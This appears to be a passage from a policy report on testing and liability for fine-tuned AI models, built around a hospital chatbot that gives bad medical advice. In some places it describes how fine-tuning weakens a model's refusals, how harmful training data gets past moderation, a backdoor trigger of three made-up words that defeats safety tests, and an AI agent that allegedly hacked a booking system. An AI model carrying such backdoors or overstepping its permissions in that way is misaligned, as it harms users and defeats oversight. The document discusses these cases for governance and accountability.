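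The duty can pass to a company that modifies a finished device. If the company significantly changes the device's performance, safety specifications or intended use, it counts as a remanufacturer and has a manufacturer's responsibilities. A reseller that fine-tuned the assistant for children's hospitals would probably be a remanufacturer. It is less clear whether a hospital that fine-tuned it only for its own patients would be, because the FDA mainly regulates companies that make and sell devices, not the practice of medicine.

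### Banks and models they can't see into

Banks have long bought models from other companies, for instance to estimate whether a borrower will repay. In April 2026 federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of such models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, calls for a bank's own staff or outside experts to validate the models it buys. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. It includes examining the model's design, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring its performance over time.

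The regulators recognise that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but they don't accept this as a reason to skip validation. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model can check how many borrowers with each score repaid their loans, even if the vendor doesn't explain the formula. It can also compare the model with others. If the bank customises the model, sound practice includes documenting, justifying and evaluating the changes.

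A hospital would find this approach harder to copy. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a hospital may never find out that a bad reply led a patient to stay at home.

The guidance expressly excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that customises a credit-scoring model therefore has clear advice to evaluate its changes, but one that fine-tunes a language model to answer customers does not. The guidance isn't enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. It is also less strict about vendors than the 2011 version, which said that vendors should provide test results and that banks should require evidence of how vendors had developed their products.

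The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) covers generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence", a term from a recent executive order. It suggests that banks could apply stricter controls where a failure could have more serious consequences. A simple program that can start payments might be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

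According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. It may also adapt its validation for systems that give varying answers or depend on models that another company keeps updating. A cautious bank would count fine-tuning as a material change. But the OCC's framework sets no new requirements or expectations for banks, so an examiner would need other rules to require a test.

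Regulators are also rewriting their guidance on banks' suppliers, which they now consider too detailed. Under the proposal, a bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do when they carry out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). That gives a bank a strong reason to question suppliers before signing a contract. The proposal isn't final, and regulators have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

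### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who has to test? | What must a supplier pass on? | Does fine-tuning move the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most advanced models; providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Model documentation, but not necessarily safety results | Rarely for models; yes for a substantial change to a high-risk system |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers, mostly by methods they choose | A public report on each new frontier model | Only if the fine-tuner itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations |
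| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Public safety documents | Not for an ordinary fine-tune |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, from January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Nobody | Uses, known limitations, data categories and updates; notice if it withholds information | Only if it changes what the software is for |
| NIST's generative AI profile, voluntary | The organisation using the model | Nothing compulsory | It recommends a new risk assessment |
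| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest models; providers of high-impact AI must manage risks | No set list of test results | Possibly, after a major change of function |
| China's Interim Measures | Whoever offers the service to the public, if it could influence opinion | No test results | Yes, the provider must assess the modified service |
| FDA device rules | The manufacturer of the finished device | Nothing directly; it can send secrets to the FDA | Yes, if the change significantly affects the device |
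| US bank model guidance, not binding and not for generative AI | The bank | Nothing; the bank validates the model anyway | The bank should evaluate its own changes |
| OCC examiner framework, not binding | The bank, at its discretion | Nothing compulsory | The bank may reassess after a material change |

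## Who pays if an inadequately tested fine-tuned model does harm?

Suppose the hospital's assistant tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, and the patient has a heart attack on Saturday. Liability law determines whom the patient can sue, while the companies split the cost according to their contracts. The patient never signed those contracts, so they generally don't limit the patient's claim.

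### What developers promise their customers

A fine-tuner can expect little from a developer under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* or Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The last column covers indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's legal costs and damages.

| Terms | Testing | Fine-tuned versions | Promises about quality | If an injured person sues |
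|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its use | Not mentioned by name | None | Customer indemnifies Anthropic for claims about its data or forbidden uses |
| OpenAI | Customer alone must evaluate outputs | Not mentioned by name | Service will broadly match its documentation | Customer indemnifies OpenAI for claims about its application |
| Llama 4 | Model card tells developers to test before deployment | Allowed | None | User indemnifies Meta |
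| Apache 2.0 | No requirement | Allowed, with a notice on changed files | None | No indemnity, unless a redistributor offers its own warranty |

Anthropic and OpenAI indemnify their customers only against claims about intellectual property, such as copyright. Both exclude claims that arise from a customer's own modifications. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* listed fine-tuning among the exclusions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, the company won't cover a customer that had no right to use its fine-tuning files, which implies that it may cover one that did. Even then, it would not cover a patient's injury. OpenAI also states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

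The customer's indemnity to OpenAI is broader. If the supplier had built its assistant on an OpenAI model and the patient sued OpenAI, the supplier would have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. Anthropic's version covers fewer claims, but it includes those related to data the customer provides, which could mean training examples and perhaps the patient's message.

Both companies also limit what a customer can recover from them to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months. A supplier that paid $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, however large the patient's award. OpenAI makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. The limit doesn't apply to indemnities, so there is no cap on what the supplier might owe OpenAI. Both companies also exclude most indirect losses, and OpenAI kept this exclusion in its January 2026 agreement, according to a clause reproduced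 in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

Companies that host fine-tuning may promise even less. Under its *Service Terms of Use*, Thinking Machines accepts no responsibility or liability to customers for the creation of fine-tuned models. Customers must decide for themselves whether their data are appropriate and sufficient.

Microsoft makes one kind of protection depend on testing. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires an Azure OpenAI customer to test its product for copied material, fix any significant problem and keep a report to show Microsoft if someone sues. The same approach could work for safety, but this commitment covers only intellectual property. A supplier could therefore have a contractual reason to test whether its assistant reproduces newspaper articles but no contractual reason to test its answers about chest pain.

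### Meta's instruction to test

The hypothetical supplier downloaded its model for free, so it has no annual fee to recover and probably no contract beyond the licence. If it had chosen Llama, it would also have agreed to indemnify Meta against any third-party claim related to its use or distribution of the model, under a licence clause quoted by ConductAtlas.

Meta is unusually clear that developers must do their own testing. In its Llama 4 model card, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Developer Responsibility for Safety Testing*, Meta tells them to carry out "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications" before deployment. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* card also allows developers to fine-tune the model for languages beyond the 12 it supports, but makes them responsible for doing so safely.

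The instruction sets no minimum standard, and Meta might find it hard to enforce as a licence term because it is in the model card and uses the word "should". If a case went to court, though, a supplier that skipped the tests could hardly claim it had not been warned, and Meta could cite the warning as evidence of its own care.

Apache 2.0 contains no such instruction. It excludes the contributors' liability, even for negligence, as far as the law allows. A supplier can offer the hospital a warranty on its fine-tuned version, but only on its own behalf, and the supplier must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims.

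### Why use policies are hard to enforce

Developers can also publish an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model. In their audit of 500 popular open-weight models, Chae and colleagues found that only 106 (21.2%) had a model card that referred to such a policy. Of these, 89 had custom licences such as Llama's. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. By contrast, 307 models (61.4%) had permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT.

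Chae and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that developers can enforce these policies:

- Users may never have agreed to the policy. American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, as in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014).
- Many users may not know that a policy exists. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it.
- The licence may contradict the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without restricting uses, so a separate ban on some uses may have no legal force.
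- The developer usually can't see what people do with weights they have downloaded.

Open-source licences are mainly copyright licences, and Chae and colleagues think courts are unlikely to treat model weights as copyrightable because copyright requires a human author. If they are right, a developer might have no copyright claim against someone who ignored the licence's conditions.

They propose a version of Apache 2.0 for models, with the use policy attached. That would remove the contradiction but wouldn't help a developer discover violations, so they also want hosting sites to restrict or remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Neither measure would do much about the hospital's assistant, because the supplier's mistake was to test the model badly, and answering patients' messages may be an acceptable use.

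### Negligence: who should have taken more care?

In most countries, an injured person can claim compensation from someone who failed to take reasonable care. The injured person usually has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused the injury.

The supplier has the weakest defence. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) is a close parallel. A wheel that Buick had bought from another manufacturer collapsed and injured a driver. New York's highest court held that Buick had a duty to inspect the car, including parts it hadn't made, and that this duty extended to people who hadn't bought the car directly from it. The supplier similarly built a product around another company's component. It also altered that component, and research showing that fine-tuning can weaken safety had been public since 2023.

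The hospital owes its patients a duty of care too, but whether it acted reasonably depends on what it asked the supplier. Even a hospital that doesn't understand low-rank adaptation can be expected to ask whether anyone has tested the assistant on urgent symptoms, and to have a nurse check the replies if nobody has. A court might reasonably accept that the hospital relied on a specialist if the specialist had given it relevant test results, but in the example the hospital only assumed that such results existed.

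The developer's position is harder to judge. It could argue that the supplier's fine-tuning broke the causal chain between the original model and the injury. Courts are more likely to accept that argument if the fine-tuning was unforeseeable, but fine-tuning is a common reason to download weights, and its risks are well documented. A developer would look careless if it knew that fine-tuning on 100 examples made its model's refusals collapse and didn't warn anyone. If it had published the result and told fine-tuners to test again, a court could more easily blame a supplier that ignored the warning. A developer that said nothing would be protected only if the patient couldn't show what the developer knew or should have known.

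The patient must also prove that better care would have prevented the injury. If both versions of the model still exist, an expert could give each one the patient's message 100 times. Suppose advice to wait appeared in 2 of the original version's replies and 60 of the fine-tuned version's. That would be good evidence that fine-tuning caused the bad advice, and it would suggest that a test with similar messages would have revealed the fault. If the advice appeared in 55 of the original version's replies instead, most of the fault was there before the supplier fine-tuned the model, although the supplier should still have found it.

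This evidence can disappear. OpenAI, for example, plans to shut down GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. A patient who sued later might have to rely on saved replies, unless OpenAI had kept the weights and a court could order it to run them. A supplier that downloaded its model can keep both copies.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The harm can include death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological injury.

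The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles a long dispute over whether the 1985 version covered software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, so they could still find an assistant sold for answering patients defective despite a disclaimer in small print. A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the Directive.

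The supplier is the assistant's manufacturer because it sells the finished product. A base model built into the assistant is probably a component, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable. If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and that company can then try to recover a share from the other.

The parties are likely to dispute what counts as a defect in the base model. Suppose the model responded well to messages about chest pain until the supplier trained it on 5,000 messages. The developer could say that it supplied a sound component and the supplier damaged it. The patient could reply that a model intended for fine-tuning is defective if ordinary fine-tuning makes it dangerous. The patient's argument is stronger if the developer advertised the model for medical fine-tuning, and weaker if the developer warned that every modified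 version needed new safety tests.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. If product-safety law defines a substantial modification for that type of product, courts use that definition. Otherwise, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and must create a new hazard or change or increase an existing one. No minimum amount of computing is required, so even a fine-tune as small as the supplier's could count.

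The table shows how these rules apply to four possible causes of the patient's injury, assuming the patient can prove that the defect existed and caused the harm.

| Where the fault came from | Who would probably be liable under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The base model, which the developer supplied commercially | Supplier and developer |
| The base model, which its developer released free and open-source outside any commercial activity | Supplier |
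| The supplier's fine-tuning | Supplier; the developer only if the model's fragility counts as a defect |
| The hospital's own later fine-tuning of the supplier's tool | Hospital, if the modification is substantial |

The second case reflects an exemption for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would have a good claim to this exemption, but it is less clear whether a large company qualifies when it gives away weights and makes money from related services. When the developer is exempt, the supplier is still liable for faults in the original model, so it has a financial reason to test for faults it didn't cause.

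Manufacturers can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although countries may restrict this defence. The supplier would struggle to use it, because sending the assistant a few hundred messages about chest pain would have revealed the problem. The defence would be more likely to succeed if the defect were a hidden trigger that no known method could detect.

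The Directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the patient shows that the claim is plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

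A patient could thus obtain the test results that the developer never gave to the supplier if the developer was a defendant, but an exempt developer probably wouldn't be one. A company also can't disclose tests that it never ran. But a supplier with no safety results would have little evidence to rebut a presumption that its product was defective. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, failure to meet a mandatory safety requirement could itself lead the court to presume a defect.

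### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The revised Directive is less useful against a hospital that only used the assistant, because the hospital didn't manufacture it. The patient would have to rely on national negligence law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order the providers and users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did.

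The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National courts therefore still decide how to treat these claims, and a hospital in Lisbon may get a different result from one in Warsaw.

Calls for a replacement grew after AI agents reached external organisations while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, saw gaps in the law. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, maintained that the AI Act was enough to address the risks from autonomous agents.

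The two sides are partly talking about different things. The AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine a developer, but a fine doesn't compensate anyone. The Product Liability Directive does provide compensation, but it may not cover a model that escapes during testing, because that model may not yet be on the market. The hospital's patient is in a better position to claim compensation than the victim of such an escape, because the supplier had sold the assistant.

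### Few court decisions on who pays

A lawsuit over the chatbot service Character.AI came close to testing how the law divides responsibility between a product company and a supplier of its technology. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that Google had contributed to the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against both to proceed, including a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

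In this preliminary ruling, the judge had to assume the allegations were true and decided only that they could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what share Google should bear. Google's alleged involvement was also much closer than that of a developer whose weights a stranger has downloaded. Even so, the ruling shows that supplying only the underlying technology doesn't guarantee early dismissal from a lawsuit.

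Other cases concern companies further down the chain. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, so a hospital would be unwise to rely on the same defence. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against the company that supplied employers' screening software. The court accepted that the supplier might have acted as the employers' agent, so in some cases a supplier may be directly liable even though its customer makes the final decision.

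None of these rulings settles what happens when a customer fine-tunes another company's model and fails to test it. In February 2026, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* still described competing views on whether and how liability standards should apply to AI.

A patient who wins a lawsuit may also find that the company can't pay. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by October 2026, according to Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction* (2026). A small, uninsured medical software company could fail after a single large award. The patient would then have good reason to seek damages from the hospital and the developer, even if both played a smaller part in the harm.

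### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Kahn's example is the owner of a tiger, who in many places must compensate anyone the animal hurts. The EU's product liability rules are a limited version, because the injured person still has to prove a defect. Some current proposals would make AI companies pay without proof of a defect.

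Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues for holding developers strictly liable when the most powerful systems cause catastrophes. He compares developing and releasing these systems to other extremely hazardous activities and points out that the losses could be too great for a victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. Strict liability would also spare victims from working out which precaution the developer had missed, which is a real advantage when the developer holds most of the evidence. A developer that expected to pay would have reason to test how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning, even if no regulator required it.

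The rule would probably not help the hospital's patient, because the base model is far from the most powerful and one heart attack is not a catastrophe in Tsalidis's sense. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stronger liability, also says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* that he is less concerned with products such as AI doctors than with harm to people who never chose to deal with an AI company. Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports an incident in Australia that is closer to his concern, in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

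Axios notes that the model's maker, the cloud host, the company that customised the agent and the user might share the blame for such harm. Strict liability doesn't by itself determine which of them should pay. If the developer always paid, a fine-tuner would have less reason to test its own changes. If only the deployer paid, a developer could reduce its liability by releasing a risky model's weights and leaving others to deploy it.

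Open-weight models make the choice harder, because their developers have little control over how others use them and can't charge more for risky applications. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source development. Developers might stop releasing models if they could have to pay for harm caused by any version a stranger fine-tunes.

Some legal scholars reject special treatment for open models. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares it to the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits, and argues that a giver should still take care even when the gift benefits society. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and closed models to the same standards, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. These are good arguments against immunity, but Choi's is about due care, so it doesn't show that a careful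 open-weight developer should pay for every injury.

Kahn's other main objection is that strict liability might reduce competition by pushing AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for a supplier's mistakes might prefer to sell the hospital an assistant itself, because it could then control the training, tests and filters. This could close some of the information gaps between companies, but hospitals would have fewer suppliers to choose from, and small firms with specialist medical knowledge could lose access to the best models.

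Another proposal, described in ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), would give companies immunity from liability if they accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. A developer might share more test results if patients couldn't use them against it. But the patient would lose a claim for compensation, and an audit of the base model wouldn't reveal how the supplier's fine-tuning had changed its advice on chest pain.

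## How should responsibility for testing be divided?

Liability rules determine who pays after a patient is harmed. They give companies a reason to test beforehand but don't settle which company should run which test. In the hospital example, the developer, the software company that fine-tuned the model and the hospital each left the testing to someone else.

Writers have proposed four main answers. The developer could do most of the testing. The company that changes or uses the model could do it. The host that runs the fine-tuning could check the result. Or they could all share the work according to what each controls. Some writers hold more than one of these views, since giving one company a duty doesn't excuse the others.

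### Why testing becomes someone else's job

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies, at universities and in open-source projects. The interviewees generally accepted that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it.

One person compared their work to building pipe-making equipment that a customer then used to produce gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demos from open-source components didn't take full responsibility for the components because other people had written them. He didn't consider biased translations his job either, because "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". The technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers.

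Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that engineers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but engineers can come to treat everything outside their own part as someone else's concern. The supplier in the hospital example was wrong to treat the base model as a finished part of this kind, because fine-tuning changes the model.

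Responsibility can also be neglected within a company. One interviewee had no time set aside for responsible AI work because no manager had asked for it, and some teams gave the safety paperwork to contractors. A law that requires "the supplier" to test may therefore achieve little unless someone at the supplier has the time to test and the authority to delay a release.

The interviews took place before most companies had begun fine-tuning large language models, and they can't show how often firms skip tests. But they fit Gao and colleagues' later finding that some practitioners simply trusted their models' suppliers.

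Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the structure of the chain causes much of the problem. They define accountability as an arrangement in which one party has to explain its conduct to another, which can impose consequences. This works only if someone can identify the right party. A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but little about anyone further away. They call this limit the accountability horizon. Assessing risk properly requires knowing how a model was made and how people will use it, so in many cases no single company can do it reliably.

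Cobbe and colleagues don't think ignorance is the whole explanation. A large AI provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for its whole product. The provider can therefore write terms that let it change or withdraw the service at will while disclaiming responsibility for what happens. OpenAI's terms, which make the customer alone responsible for evaluating outputs, largely fit this argument. But they were writing about models that run on a provider's servers. A developer that releases its model's weights can also disclaim responsibility, but it gives up most of its control over the model.

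### The case for the developer

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to make AI companies accountable. Its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) reports good arguments for focusing on developers, who make critical early decisions, know things about the model that nobody else does, and may be best placed to manage some of the risks. Williams and colleagues add that developers generally have the money to take effective measures.

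One piece of work by a developer can also help everyone who builds on its model. Suppose 1,000 companies fine-tune the same model and each spends $5,000 to find out that training on customer messages weakens its refusals. Together they spend $5 million learning much the same thing. The developer could instead fine-tune the model on ten typical datasets before release and publish the results. Each company would still have to test its own version, but it would know which problems to check for first.

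Developers are better equipped than almost any fine-tuner to run some tests, especially tests for dangerous capabilities. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, told NTIA that testing a model only under its intended conditions was not enough, and that thorough evaluations should include red teaming by people who could fine-tune the model.

A developer can't foresee what every customer will do. Khan and colleagues' mixed results suggest that a developer that tried ten medical datasets could still be wrong about the eleventh. This is a good reason not to rely on the developer for the final test, but a much weaker reason for the developer to skip its own testing.

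### The open-model defence

Developers of open-weight models also object that they can't recall released weights or monitor their use. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore consider it "intrinsically challenging, if not impossible" for open developers to meet duties that make them responsible for downstream use.

They also point to what society would lose if such duties discouraged open releases. Companies can adapt an open-weight model on their own machines without sending confidential data to anyone, which is especially useful in health care. Outside researchers can inspect the model, and small firms can compete without paying to train one from scratch. The hospital's supplier benefits because it could keep patients' messages on its own computers and start from a model it could not have afforded to build.

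Kapoor and colleagues also question how much danger open models add. They argue that researchers should measure marginal risk, the extra risk open models pose compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They examined seven studies of misuse, on subjects from scams to biological weapons, and found that six had left out part of the analysis needed to show marginal risk. But this part of their argument concerns deliberate misuse, so it has little bearing on a supplier that weakens a model by accident.

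The main reply to the open-model defence is that the developer had complete control of the model until it released the weights. It could have fine-tuned the model in a few ordinary ways, measured the damage and published the results without monitoring anyone. It also chose a release it couldn't reverse, which is a reason to test more carefully beforehand.

Kapoor and colleagues could accept most of this reply, because they object mainly to duties that depend on controlling later use. They acknowledge that the division of responsibility for open models is unclear. They want developers to state which safety practices they have carried out and which they leave to others, so that downstream companies can fill the gaps or negotiate for the developer to do more. However, a company that downloads a model for free has little bargaining power.

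### The case for the company that changes or uses the model

Qi and colleagues give the example of an education company that fine-tunes a model for a school tutoring app. They argue that the company shouldn't rely on the original model's safety alone and "must make the same safety investment" as the original developer. Peter Henderson, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the open-model defence. The two arguments fit together, since someone else needs to answer for later changes if the original developer can't.

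The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on operators, the organisations that deploy algorithms, because operators' decisions have the most influence on how an algorithm affects society. The hospital example partly supports this. The hospital decides whether a nurse reads each draft or the assistant replies to patients directly, and that choice may matter more than any difference between two base models.

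Taken literally, the demand for equal investment is unrealistic for a small medical software company. A more reasonable version would require the fine-tuned model to be at least as safe as the original for its intended use.

Repairing a model that fails a safety test may be difficult. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the harmless Alpaca data, 31.8% of its answers to harmful requests received the worst possible score. Mixing 500 safety examples into the training data reduced the figure to 19.7%. With 1,000 safety examples it was 22.1%, so doubling the number brought no further benefit. The model was still less safe than it had been before fine-tuning. For a duty to test to be worth much, a company in this position would have to be willing to try gentler training settings, add a filter, choose another model or cancel the release.

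Cobbe and colleagues raise a different objection, this one to a draft of the EU AI Act. Under the draft, a customer that used an AI service for a purpose its provider hadn't intended could have become responsible for how the provider had trained and tested it. The customer couldn't have complied, because it had no access to that work. Cobbe and colleagues feared that customers would pretend to comply, while the firm that had built the system would have no obligations.

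This is a strong argument against making a fine-tuner vouch for someone else's training, but a weaker one against making it test its own model. The hospital's supplier can send the assistant 590 messages about chest pain without knowing anything about the pretraining data. The objection does apply to hidden triggers and dangerous capabilities, which the supplier has little chance of finding by itself.

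Cost is a weaker objection for a product like this one. Even if a nurse read every test answer, the expense would be modest for a company that sells software to hospitals. The hospital could help by providing realistic messages and some of the nurse's time. It could also refuse to buy the assistant until it had seen the test results, which might influence the supplier more than a new regulation would.

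### Checks by the host

Qi and colleagues argue that a company that runs a fine-tuning API should use its control over the training process. It could add safety examples to every customer's data, test each fine-tuned model on a large set of harmful requests and hold back any model that failed. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by members of the same team, argues that these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. It advises policymakers to focus more on later use, information sharing and reducing risk than on whether a model is open or closed.

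Hosts can check the customer's training data, the finished model, or both, as Microsoft does. For a company like the hospital's supplier, screening the data is less useful than testing the model, because the supplier's 5,000 messages contain nothing harmful. Screening can also miss obvious attacks. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful training examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted all 100. A judge based on GPT-4 caught every one, so better screening was already possible.

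Customers may also object to a host inspecting confidential data. Testing the finished model avoids much of this problem, because the host can send its own prompts instead of reading the patients' messages. AWS could do this for models on Bedrock without revealing anything about its customers to Anthropic or Meta.

A determined attacker can still get past a test of the finished model. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three made-up words. In an ordinary test, 4.2% of its answers received the worst score, but 63.3% did when the three words were added to the requests.

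The hospital's supplier is more likely to take a pass on the host's general test as clearance to advise patients than to act as an attacker, so the host would have to state clearly what it tested. The host should also allow appeals, since automated judges make mistakes and a wrong verdict could keep a company's product off the market. Cobbe and colleagues warn that providers can already use their APIs to put customers out of business.

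None of this helps if the supplier fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own computers. If it rents general-purpose machines, the cloud company may not know which model is running on them. Kapoor and colleagues note that specialised model-hosting services do know, so developers could arrange some monitoring with them.

### Dividing the work by control

NTIA concluded that both developers and deployers should be accountable, and many commenters wanted each company's responsibility to match its role. NTIA also wanted developers to tell deployers what the model was for, and deployers to report back on their changes and what happened in use. NTIA left the detailed division of responsibility to others.

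Reed and colleagues suggest four criteria for dividing responsibility: how much each company contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have done to prevent the harm. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) says the way a developer releases a model should also affect who is accountable. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg call their version of shared duties "federated compliance".

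EU data protection law offers a partial precedent. As Cobbe and colleagues explain, the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that several organisations can be responsible for the same chain of data processing. Each is generally responsible only for the parts it influences. The facts matter more than the labels in a contract, and an organisation can't escape its obligations by using someone else's platform. If courts treated AI testing the same way, a developer could still be blamed for a fault that only it could have found, even if the contract made the customer alone responsible for evaluation.

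When organisations share responsibility for testing, each may assume that another has done it. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists supply chains that cross several organisations among the conditions under which nobody can be held to account for AI. Joint controllers under data protection law are also expected to agree on who does what, which is hard for companies that have never heard of each other. The hospital's supplier and the developer of its open-weight model are an extreme case.

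Assigning specific tests to each company would avoid some of this confusion. A supplier would know what to do if asked to test the finished assistant on urgent symptoms in English and Spanish, but not if assigned 30% of the responsibility for safety. The table compares the hospital's supplier in two situations to show which tests each company could reasonably take on.

| | The supplier downloads the weights | The supplier uses the developer's own fine-tuning API |
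|---|---|---|
| Control | The developer can change the model only before release. The supplier controls the training, filters and launch. | The developer can add safety data, stop the job or block the result. The supplier chooses the examples and designs the product. |
| Knowledge | The developer knows the original model but not that the supplier exists. The supplier can compare both versions. | The developer can test both versions but doesn't know what the hospital's patients need. The supplier sees only outputs. |
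| Cost | The supplier pays for every test of the fine-tuned model. | The developer can run one automated test on every customer's model. The supplier still needs nurses to judge medical answers. |
| Number of companies | One developer, and an unknown number of fine-tuners | One developer, and a list of its customers |

When the supplier fine-tunes downloaded weights, it has to run nearly all the tests on the resulting model, since nobody else can. Before release, the developer can do its share by measuring dangerous capabilities and testing how ordinary fine-tuning affects refusals. The argument that developers should do most of the testing is therefore weakest for open-weight models, the kind the supplier chose.

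The case for making the developer test is much stronger when customers fine-tune the model through its API. The developer knows who its customers are, has the model from before and after fine-tuning, and can spread the cost of a standard test over all of them. It has no good excuse for letting a customer deploy a model without a general test of whether it still refuses harmful requests. The supplier still has to test the medical advice, because the developer has no nurses and may never have seen a message from a worried patient.

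Responsibility is harder to divide when a separate cloud company runs the API. The host has the fine-tuned model, while the developer knows the original's weaknesses and has the tests that revealed them. The developer could give its tests to the host, which could run them without telling the developer anything about the supplier. If neither company had a duty to arrange this, the supplier would be almost as badly informed as if it had downloaded the weights, and would have less access to the model.

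The hospital's role is similar in all these cases. It knows what patients write and decides how staff will use the replies, so it should help choose the test messages and test the assistant in its own setting before patients rely on it.

### Three options for governments

Williams and colleagues compare three ways a government could deal with the risks that fine-tuners create. They assume that it will regulate base model developers in any case, and they focus on the EU and the UK.

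The government could regulate fine-tuners directly by requiring them to register, update the developer's documentation, test the modified model, repair weakened safeguards or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a company that had made a model dangerous without going through the developer. Well-meaning companies would know what was expected of them, and even a simple register would show regulators how many fine-tuners there are.

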